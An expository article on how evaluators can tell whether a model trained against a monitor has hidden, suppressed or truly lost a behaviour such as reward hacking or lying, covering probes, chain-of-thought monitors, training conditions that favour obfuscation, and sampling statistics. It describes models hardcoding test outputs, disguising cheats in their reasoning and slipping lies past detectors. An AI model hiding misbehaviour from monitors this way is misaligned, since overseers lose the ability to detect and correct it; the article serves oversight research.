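# Telling whether an obfuscated model has hidden a behavior or lost it

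## What a silent monitor can and cannot show

Developers sometimes train an AI model against a monitor, meaning any tool that scores the model's text or internal states for signs of an unwanted behavior. For example, a coding model might learn by trial and error, writing programs and earning reward when they pass automatic tests. Early in training, some of its programs pass without solving the problem, so the developer adds a monitor that flags apparent cheating, and subtracts reward for each flag. As training continues, the flags almost stop. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat as much as before in a form the monitor no longer detects, and the flag count would look the same in both cases.

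Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by a shortcut that does not do the intended task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a simple example, in which a coding agent opens the file of test cases, finds the exact inputs and expected outputs, and writes a program that returns those outputs instead of computing them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that frontier coding models also tend to obtain the answers to hard tasks rather than derive them.

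A model's measured rate of cheating depends partly on what counts as cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* counts acts, so an agent that edits the tests has cheated even if its program turns out to be correct, but one that only looks at the test files has not. Counting by outcome would give a different rate from the same transcripts.

### What monitors read

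Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes such a monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. The monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for one to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. This method has caught real misbehavior because models often state it outright in their reasoning (Korbak et al. give the example "Let's hack").

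Other monitors read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as deception, from those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the text if the total is above zero. The score is z = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b come from fitting the probe to labeled examples. For a deception probe, the points where z = 0 form a flat boundary between activations it classifies as honest and those it classifies as deceptive. A frozen probe stays unchanged while the model trains against it. After training, an evaluator can fit a fresh probe from scratch on the model's new activations.

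### Hiding in the text and hiding in the activations

Obfuscation is a change in a model's text or activations that lowers a monitor's score while the behavior continues. It doesn't require a plan, because training strengthens whatever earned more reward, and a cheating program earns more when the reasoning that accompanies it is bland than when it admits the cheating.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts the written reasoning found beside a known cheat into three classes, according to whether the model acknowledges, disguises or hides the cheat. A model that acknowledges the cheat names the mechanism, such as a plan to hardcode the outputs. A model that disguises it describes the same manipulation under a false purpose, such as a security measure or the standard test setup. A model that hides it leaves it out, so the reasoning reads as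 a good-faith attempt at the problem. A text monitor should catch an acknowledged cheat but may well accept a disguised one. If the cheat is hidden, the monitor can detect it only from the code.

A model can easily cheat by hardcoding an expected output without writing the plan down, because this takes little more than an if-statement. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning is informative. On hard tasks, models need it as working memory, because a long series of steps does not fit into one pass through the network. On easier tasks, models merely tend to write their steps out. Hardcoding is easy, so any mention of it in the reasoning is a habit that training can remove. Korbak and colleagues conclude that where a task does not require thinking out loud, monitoring the chain of thought does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety. The set of such tasks is probably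 growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect.

A model with clean text may still carry the evidence in its activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with trained-in hidden goals, comparing each model's false denials of its own goal with honest denials of goals it did not have. With the chain of thought cut out, one type of probe reached a median AUROC of about 0.91. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.)

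Activations can shift as well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as the training signal to make models less willing to help with harmful requests. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but anyone reading the answers could still see that they were harmful. A text monitor can therefore keep working when a probe fails, and the reverse can also happen, so an evaluator who knows which kind of monitor was used in training knows which kind to distrust first.

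That knowledge is not always available, because the pressure can arise by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs at OpenAI in which the language models grading transcripts had access to the chain of thought. It adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three of its models in 8% of training episodes.

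### Hidden, dormant and lost behavior

When a monitor stops flagging cheating, the behavior may be hidden, dormant, or lost. Hidden behavior still occurs in ordinary use, but the monitor no longer flags it. Dormant behavior does not appear in the tests but returns under other conditions or after slight retraining. Lost behavior does not occur, and is no easier to induce than in a comparable model that never had it.

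To tell whether a behavior is hidden or dormant, an evaluator needs a behavioral label, which is a judgment of whether the behavior occurred, made without using the monitor. For the coding model, this could mean running its programs on tests that were not used in its training. Programs that pass the visible tests by returning stored answers will fail the unseen ones, which shows that the cheating is hidden from the monitor. The same tests help distinguish hidden from lost behavior. One clear cheat is enough to rule out loss, but even a thousand clean programs rule out hiding only for problems similar to the ones tested.

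If a model doesn't cheat during a test, the behavior could be either dormant or lost. To find out which, the evaluator has to try to revive it by changing the prompt or the tools, or by briefly retraining the model on a few examples of cheating. The evaluator does the same to a comparison model that never cheated. If cheating appears sooner or more often in the model that trained against the monitor, the behavior was dormant.

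The comparison model matters because a test of ability alone would never show that a model had lost this cheat. Any useful coding model can write an if-statement that returns an expected output. Training can remove only its readiness to cheat this way.

### One alarm rate, two unknowns

Simple arithmetic shows why the flag count cannot settle the matter. Let A be the alarm rate, the share of all programs that the monitor flags. Let r be the behavior's rate, here the share of programs that cheat. The monitor's detection rate t is the share of cheating programs it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of honest programs it flags. Every flag lands on a cheating program or on an honest one, so

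A = r·t + (1 − r)·f

Suppose the monitor flags 1% of non-cheating programs both before and after training against it (f = 0.01). Before training, 60% of programs cheat and the monitor catches 80% of those, so the alarm rate is A = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.484. After training, the alarm rate is 0.03, which is consistent with two very different models.

| | Cheating rate r | Detection rate t | Flags per 1,000 programs | Cheats missed per 1,000 |
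|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.80 | 484 | 120 |
| After, if cheating has nearly stopped | about 0.025 | 0.80 | 30 | about 5 |
| After, if cheating continues as before | 0.60 | about 0.043 | 30 | 574 |

Many intermediate cases also fit. The identity rearranges to r·(t − f) = A − f, which here means r·(t − 0.01) = 0.02. A cheating rate of 0.10 with a detection rate of 0.21 satisfies it, and so does 0.30 with about 0.077. Even if the monitor caught every cheat, it would take a cheating rate of about 0.02 to produce this many flags, so the alarm rate sets a minimum cheating rate. It doesn't set a maximum, because every program could be a cheat if t were 0.03. The minimum holds only if f stays at 0.01, since a false-alarm rate of 0.03 with no cheating would also produce 30 flags.

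Solving the identity for r gives r = (A − f)/(t − f). This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. Using the detection rate from before training as t gives a reassuring r of about 0.025, but this estimate is valid only if training did not change t, which is in doubt here.

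Detection rates differ between models even when nobody has trained against the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* says that monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model judge the biology answers of two others. The gap t − f, a usual measure of a test's quality, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A gap as small as 0.09 also makes the correction unstable, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse which of them looked better.

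A reading at or near zero is the least informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for agents that carry out transactions, notes that a judge reporting 0% defects puts no bound on the true defect rate without independent labels. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) found the same problem with a monitor inside a training loop, where near-zero scores accompanied both modest and near-total cheating.

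The remedy is to estimate r or t separately, and every further check is a way of doing so. In the worked example, labeling a few programs by hand would help a lot. Of the 970 programs without a flag, about 5 are cheats if the model has nearly stopped cheating, and 574 are if it has not. A random sample of 20 would most likely contain no cheats in the first case and about a dozen in the second. Real cases are harder, mainly because it is harder to judge reliably whether each program is a cheat.

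### Does, could and represents

People who ask whether training removed a behavior may mean whether the model still does it, whether it still could, or whether it still represents the concept. The first question is about r in ordinary use. The second, here, is about how readily the behavior returns, which separates dormant behaviors from lost ones. The third is about what the model's activations contain, and answering it doesn't settle either of the others.

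A model may need to represent deception in order to avoid it, much as an auditor has to know what fraud looks like. Besides the frozen probes, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested probes that were refitted as the model changed, and training against these did improve the behavior. When asked for an article proving that the T. rex never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model disputed the premise. With one type of probe, the model's honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.70. A fresh probe could still distinguish honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as before training. An evaluator would have been wrong to take that 0.99 as a sign of continuing dishonesty.

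A probe can also miss a behavior that a model does have. One of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* had learned to underperform at mathematics, but the probe did little better than guessing on its denials, with an AUROC of 0.63. The study's follow-up work suggests that the model did not necessarily believe it had such a goal in that setting. If it didn't, its denials were false but were not lies. When the prompt included an example of the underperformance, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

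*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a "deception" feature found in a model's activations might help cause the deception or might be a side product of it, so finding the feature does not show what drives the behavior. Failing to find a feature also proves little about whether it is gone. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), linear probes fell to near chance after training had suppressed a feature, but a more flexible classifier still reached an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93.

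An evaluator can first use the training setup to estimate roughly how likely hiding is, then measure the behavior directly and try to bring it back. The next steps are to look for signs of shortcuts that do not depend on the written reasoning, use fresh probes, intervene on internal states and measure lost capability. The evaluator then has to weigh the results together, giving less weight to any check that training or model selection has targeted.

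## How training conditions change the odds of hiding

Before running any test, an evaluator can estimate the odds of hiding from how the developer trained the model. The odds are the probability that the behavior is hidden divided by the probability that it has stopped. Odds of 1 to 4 mean the evaluator expects hiding in one of every five similar training runs. The odds depend mostly on whether hiding would have earned more reward than stopping, and on how easily training could produce a way to hide. Researchers have studied too few training runs to give an exact figure, but their experiments show which conditions raise or lower the odds.

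### Honest and evasive models from the same setup

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes using a lie detector while training language models. Some of the models became honest, and others kept lying in ways the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave first built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has background instructions containing several facts, a user question related to at least one of them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant runs in a phone app that recommended age-inappropriate content to minors because of a filtering fault. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and says app use rose by 12%. Since the facts are in the conversation, a judge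 can label each answer without using the detector. They used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The detector was a probe. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the data, using the true labels, on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They then simulated two kinds of labeler for the remaining data. A cheap labeler prefers a plausible lie to the truth, and an expensive one prefers the truth but reviews only the answers that the detector flags. A lie that the detector missed was worth +2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. A formula turned these values into a choice between the two answers in each pair:

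P(lie preferred) = e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

An undetected lie is therefore chosen over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave's text gives the second figure as 5%, but their formula gives 12%.) The detector had no other role in training, so the models could learn about it only through these choices.

Two training methods then used the same labels. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, trained on the labelers' choices, scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) instead trains the model on the fixed pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

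Under GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. An appendix gives a threshold nearer 60%, so the exact value is uncertain. When the detector caught more than 90%, the models were mostly honest. Under DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, so at the upper end of that range, DPO had barely changed how often the model lied.

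### Learning from its own attempts

The GRPO models lied so much because, by trying many answers, they had found kinds of lie that the detector missed. Each of those lies earned a reward of about 2, while the truth earned 1. If a model instead told lies like those in the dataset, and the detector caught a share t of them, the average lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. That is more than the truth earns only when t is below one third. At t = 0.7 the average lie earns −0.1, and the labelers prefer the truth in about 70% of pairs.

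A detection rate measured before training can therefore collapse during it, as in the second case of the coding example.

DPO training uses only one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to separate the wording that got a lie past the detector from everything else in the answer. Cundy and Gleave suggest that their DPO models mainly learned how often the labelers preferred lies overall. A coding model that learns by trial and error is closer to GRPO than to DPO, so an evaluator should start with higher odds that it has hidden the behavior.

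### The detector's accuracy

A more accurate detector leaves fewer examples of successful lies in the training data. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 70% misses 18,000, and one that catches 95% misses 3,000. The reward model has to learn what a successful lie looks like from those examples. In one variant, Cundy and Gleave trained it on the exact reward values instead of the noisier choices between answers. It recognized about 55% of the missed lies when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when the rate was 88%. Between those two detection rates, the trained model's rate of lying fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in recognition could cause so large a drop, so its sharpness remains partly unexplained.

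With this better-informed reward model, the trained model also switched to honesty at a higher detection rate, about 75%. A detector that keeps a model honest with a weak reward model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

The accuracy figure in a training record may also overstate how well the detector catches the lies that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's follow-up to its earlier experiment, tested detectors that separated truthful answers from lies requested by a prompt almost perfectly. When models lied without such a request, the detectors flagged only 9% of the lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the gap may overstate the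 detectors' weakness. *Did you lie?* (2026) also found that detectors can perform much worse on lies that come from training than on lies requested by a prompt. An evaluator should therefore ask which lies the developer used to measure the detection rate.

### The KL penalty

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model. Training then maximizes

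R − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

where R is the reward, KL measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. If the reference model is mostly honest, an unusual style of lying costs more than it earns when β is large.

Cundy and Gleave varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. Deception fell toward zero as β rose. Changing β mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, probably because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them. Changing β also had little effect on DPO models.

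Very weak penalties also produced formulaic answers. At β = 0.001, every answer followed one template, beginning with "Responding with caution" in brackets and going on to vague "initial reports". An evaluator who finds the same odd phrasing across unrelated questions has some reason to suspect that the model has learned a formula that suits the grader. But the phrasing alone does not show deception. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Qwen model opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", and many of those answers were truthful.

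How much the KL penalty helps depends on how honest the reference model is. Across their experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a trained model lied more when its reference model lied more. This effect was usually about as strong as that of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. A record of a strong KL penalty should therefore include how often the reference model showed the behavior. Cundy and Gleave add that developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly low values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, which makes hiding more likely.

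### How far these results carry

Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs used a single dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. A formula simulated the labelers, and every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie. Real labelers also judge usefulness and often compare two honest answers, so the thresholds of 70 or 90% may not hold in other training runs.

The follow-up partly resolves the doubt about model size. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models of up to 405 billion parameters and fixed the KL distance instead of β, so that models of different sizes could move equally far from their references. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% from the largest model, which they trained only once. Larger models already lied less before this training, which accounts for part of the trend. As the detector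 got worse, lying rose more gradually than in the original experiment, which suggests that the sharp switch seen there depended on details of the setup.

The original experiment may also have undercounted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues graded one trained model's answers with both the earlier judge's instructions and a stricter version, and the measured lie rate rose from 57.5% to 74% under the stricter version. A human reviewer agreed with the stricter version in 28 of 33 disputed cases, mostly because the earlier one had missed lies of omission. The follow-up still relied on DolusChat and simulated labelers, so those two limits remain.

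### Lowering the old detector's threshold

If the training record includes the detector and a copy of the original model, an evaluator can reuse both. Cundy and Gleave ran the answers of three trained models through the original model and plotted the detector's scores for them alongside its scores for truthful and deceptive answers to the same 100 prompts.

One GRPO model was trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies. It lied in 8% of its answers, and its detector scores looked much like those of honest answers. Another, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its scores fell below the alarm threshold, but many were still well above those of honest answers, so a lower threshold would catch many of its lies.

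Suppose the new threshold catches half of such lies and also flags 5% of honest answers. It would then flag about 47% of answers from a model that lies 93% of the time, and about 9% from one that lies 8% of the time. The difference is easy to see, although more than half of the second model's alarms would be false.

The third model, trained with DPO, told the truth in 85% of its answers, but its scores were clearly higher than those of the honest answers in the dataset. For a model like that, a lower threshold would flag far more than 5% of truthful answers. High scores therefore give the evaluator a reason to read the flagged answers, but the evaluator cannot convert them directly into a lying rate.

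A low result is less reassuring if the developer trained on the score itself. In this experiment, every lie that scored below the threshold earned the same reward, so training did not reward lowering scores further. A penalty that grows with the score would keep pushing scores down, so a lower threshold would probably catch fewer lies.

### When nobody penalized the reasoning

Many developers try to keep the chain of thought informative by not penalizing it and applying their monitors only to the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that penalizing only the output can still make the reasoning less revealing, and identified two mechanisms.

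One is generalization. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so training it to write outputs that look safe may make all of its text look safer. The other arises because the output depends on the reasoning before it. Bland reasoning tends to lead to a bland output, which escapes the penalty, so training reinforces the bland reasoning as well. Both can be seen in the usual update rule, where q is the prompt, c the reasoning and o the output:

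change in weights ∝ average of (R_task + R_output) × [∇ log P(c | q) + ∇ log P(o | q, c)]

Each ∇ term is the direction in which changing the weights makes that piece of text more likely. The first mechanism is possible because both terms change the same weights. The second arises because R_output, the penalty on the output, multiplies the reasoning term as well as the output term.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes tests on small Qwen models. In one task, the only reliable way to get the right answer was to read it from the script that checked it. When outputs that mentioned reading the script were penalized, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. In another task, the prompt contained a hint that gave away a randomized answer. With an output penalty, the model kept using the hint but mentioned it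 much less in its reasoning. In both tasks a correct answer shows that the behavior continued, so the drop in mentions was obfuscation.

A third task gave a weaker result. The model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative. It stopped writing the expanded form in its reasoning here too, but writing it was itself the penalized behavior, so the researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation.

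Using one model for the reasoning and another for the output blocks the first mechanism, and removing R_output from the reasoning term blocks the second. Together, these remedies fully restored the reasoning's informativeness in the script task without hurting performance. They also restored it in the hint task, but the model then received almost no reward. An evaluator who finds either remedy in a training record can somewhat lower their estimate of the odds of hiding.

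Reasoning can be uninformative even when no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on rewards that contradicted the task. One reward favored answers above the stated word limit, another favored choosing one company's model when comparing two answers that people liked equally, and a third favored programs that passed some tests but failed others. On average, the models showed the rewarded behavior 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, outputs were up to three times the limit, while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Some coding models reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code".

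Yan and Hewitt propose that models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for, even as training changes what they do. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful clues, such as a draft of the program. The fact that training did not penalize the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. It is stronger evidence when the task is hard enough that the model must write out its steps, because the reasoning that models omitted in Drori and colleagues' experiments was not needed for the task.

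### Checking what the graders saw

The record can also be wrong about whether graders saw the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* traces the 8% exposure in training Claude Mythos Preview to a technical error that had already affected two earlier models unnoticed. The article suggests reading 100 random examples of the graders' exact input. If 8% of episodes contain the reasoning, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would find an error that rare at most about 1% of the time. A test that takes less effort at scale is to change only the reasoning in many transcripts and see whether the reward changes.

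Even if graders saw a model's reasoning, this may not have affected its training. OpenAI reported that access had no easily measured effect on its graders' scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. In its review, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The evidence rules out a large effect, but a grader could have penalized only rare remarks, such as mentions of power-seeking goals, without changing the general measure. Because the training runs were so large, even a small, rare penalty could have been applied many times.

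### Facts to collect about a training run

The table lists what to look for in the record. The experiments indicate whether each entry makes hiding more or less likely, but not by how much. Judging whether a model has hidden a behavior or lost it requires combining these odds with the results of tests on the model itself.

| Fact | Raises the odds of hiding | Lowers the odds of hiding |
|---|---|---|
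| Reward for the behavior when the monitor misses it | More than the honest alternative earns | No more than the honest alternative earns |
| Source of training examples | The model's own attempts | Fixed pairs of answers |
| Monitor's detection rate before training | Low, or known only for prompted or artificial cases | Above 90% on the kind of behavior the model shows |
| KL penalty | Weak, or tied to a reference model that already shows the behavior | Strong, and tied to a reference model that rarely shows it |
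| Monitor during training | Frozen | Refitted as the model changes |
| What graders saw | The reasoning, or only outputs but with a penalty on how they look | Only outputs, with separate models writing reasoning and output |
| Accuracy of the task reward | Pays for results that contradict the instructions | Matches the instructions closely |
| Need for written reasoning | The model can do the task without it | The task is too hard without it |

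## Measuring the behavior without relying on the monitor

A training record gives only rough odds that the model is hiding the behavior, so the next step is to measure how often the trained model misbehaves. For the coding model, the evaluator estimates the cheating rate r from outputs that tests, people or a separate judge have labeled without the monitor. The evaluator first decides what counts as cheating, then picks comparison models, samples outputs from all the models, and reports each rate with an interval.

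### Choosing a behavioral label

For code, the simplest label comes from held-out tests, which the model never sees. But Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that an honest program with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one. One of their trained models had to calculate how long a series of attacks leaves a target poisoned. Its program passed the visible tests but had an honest bug that miscounted overlapping attacks. Another program cheated by comparing its input with the two lists in the visible tests, returning the stored answer if it found a match and zero otherwise. Held-out tests can catch both programs.

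In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked this kind of label against human review. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems and held back up to ten tests for each. On the 145 clearly specified problems, six of the programs from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers judged two of the six to be honest attempts, one to be a cheat, and three to be heuristics, meaning partial solutions that happened to fit the tests. Three more heuristics passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures helps somewhat to sort suspected cases.

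The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded answers in four of those nine but in only one of the 145 others. A few bad tasks can account for much of a measured cheating rate, so it is best to report them separately.

Held-out tests also miss shortcuts that fail. An agent may delete one failing test and still fail another. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled attempts separately from successes in 173,561 coding transcripts. Their language-model judge was given the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it. At first it reviewed only transcripts in which the agent had passed the visible tests or edited them. An audit of the rest turned up many failed attempts, mostly emptied test files and hardcoding that did not work. Labeling these groups in full added 8,413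 cases, about a quarter of the final total, so it is worth reading a sample of whatever the labeling procedure skips. Agents can also take a shortcut and still pass the held-out tests, as happened in 150 transcripts, nearly always because the agent had added special branches for the visible inputs to a program that also worked in general.

Counting attempts is a better way to tell whether training removed the behavior than counting successes, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails still has the tendency.

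Other tasks need other labels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a medical chat model on patient questions that suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Comparing the model's reply with a physician's reference answer shows whether it gave in to a wrong suggestion. Khalifa and colleagues built a number puzzle in which the model can edit the file that checks its answer. Redoing the arithmetic with the original numbers shows with certainty whether the answer is correct.

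A label is most useful when the method that produced it doesn't miss the same cases as the monitor. If the monitor was a language model reading code, a second language model reading the same code may miss the same cheats, while running the code on new inputs would not. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the judge was given some of the same structural features of the code that one of the detectors used, so the two may agree partly for that reason.

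### Choosing comparison models

Wong and colleagues compared each monitored model with three others. The first was the model before training, which shows how often the behavior occurred at the start. The second was trained in the same way but without the monitor, which shows how often the behavior would have occurred unmonitored. The third was trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed, which shows how well a model can do without exploiting it. They also trained models against a monitor that used the true labels, to show what a monitor without errors would achieve.

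A low cheating rate is hard to interpret without an unmonitored model for comparison, though training one takes a lot of compute. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight ordinary models on their puzzle with no penalty for cheating, and six never learned to cheat. If those six had been trained with a monitor, it would have flagged nothing, and the monitoring would have looked successful. When the researchers fine-tuned the six on example solutions before the same training, two of them reached cheating rates of 80 to 90%, even though only about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. The comparison model therefore has to have the same starting point, data, and training settings as the monitored model.

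Researchers can also check the label by applying it to an unmonitored model that is known to cheat. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that nobody can judge how much a clean result shows without knowing how often the same procedure catches a model known to have the problem. If the label detects no cheating in the unmonitored model, a clean result on the monitored model is not evidence that it has stopped cheating.

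Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the data. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per condition. If none of three monitored runs ends in cheating, the true share of runs that would end in cheating could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten runs, that upper limit falls to 26%. These limits apply to the training method, while the uncertainty about a single finished model depends on how many of its outputs the evaluator has labeled.

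### Sampling outputs

The test prompts and settings should match ordinary use as closely as possible, because a test that doesn't find the behavior is evidence only about similar cases. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word, and in 85% with the usual randomness. A model that recognizes tests may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

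It helps to define the label and choose the number of outputs and the model version before seeing any results. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to stop after a run of outputs without the behavior, or to test the version that looks best.

Drawing many outputs from the same prompt yields less information than the count suggests, because a model that cheats once on a problem will probably cheat on it again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

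design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ measures how similar outputs from the same prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 outputs from each of 300 prompts and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 outputs give about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error. A sample with no cheating can't be used to estimate ρ, so one output per prompt is the safer design.

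### From counts to rates

If a model cheats at rate r, the chance that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no cases in 128 outputs, the limit is 2.3%. The table gives the number of clean outputs needed to reach lower limits.

| Cheating rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed |
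|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A small sample is enough to detect a model that cheats as often as before, but a developer who wants an upper limit below 0.1% on the cheating rate has to label about 3,000 outputs and find no cheating.

The familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. With no cases, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are also too narrow more generally. With 100 data points, those that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for k cases in n outputs is

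(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 12 cases in 128 outputs, the observed rate is 9.4% and the interval runs from 5.4% to 15.7%.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behavior's rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 10% takes only a few dozen.

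### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When a language model supplies the labels, its mistakes bias the rate, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for them as it did for the monitor. For judges, it is usual to write the formula with sensitivity, which is the detection rate t, and specificity, which is 1 − f, the share of honest outputs labeled as honest:

r = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

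Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.91 and it labels 10% of outputs as cheats. The estimated cheating rate is then r = 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. The judge wrongly flags 9% of honest outputs, so about nine in ten of its positives are mistakes. If it had flagged only 5% of outputs, the formula would give a negative rate. Evaluators usually report a negative rate as zero, but it may mean that the judge makes fewer false alarms on this model than on the examples used to measure its specificity.

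The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labeled examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the interval. If A is the observed rate, n the number of judged outputs, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of hand-labeled honest and cheating examples, then

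variance of r ≈ [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − r)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + r²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 2,000 judged outputs and 100 hand-labeled examples each of honest and cheating outputs, the 95% interval around the 1.2% estimate runs from 0 to about 7%, using Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments. Almost all of that width comes from having only 100 honest examples, because when cheating is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate affects the estimate more than anything else. With 1,000 honest examples, the upper end drops to about 4%. Judging more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

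The hand-labeled examples should come from the model under test, since a judge's error rates can change from one model to another. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing one correction between them. A related method labels a random sample of the model's outputs by hand and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

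r = hand-labeled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the hand-labeled sample)

The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In Fiedler's simulations, the method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was inaccurate.

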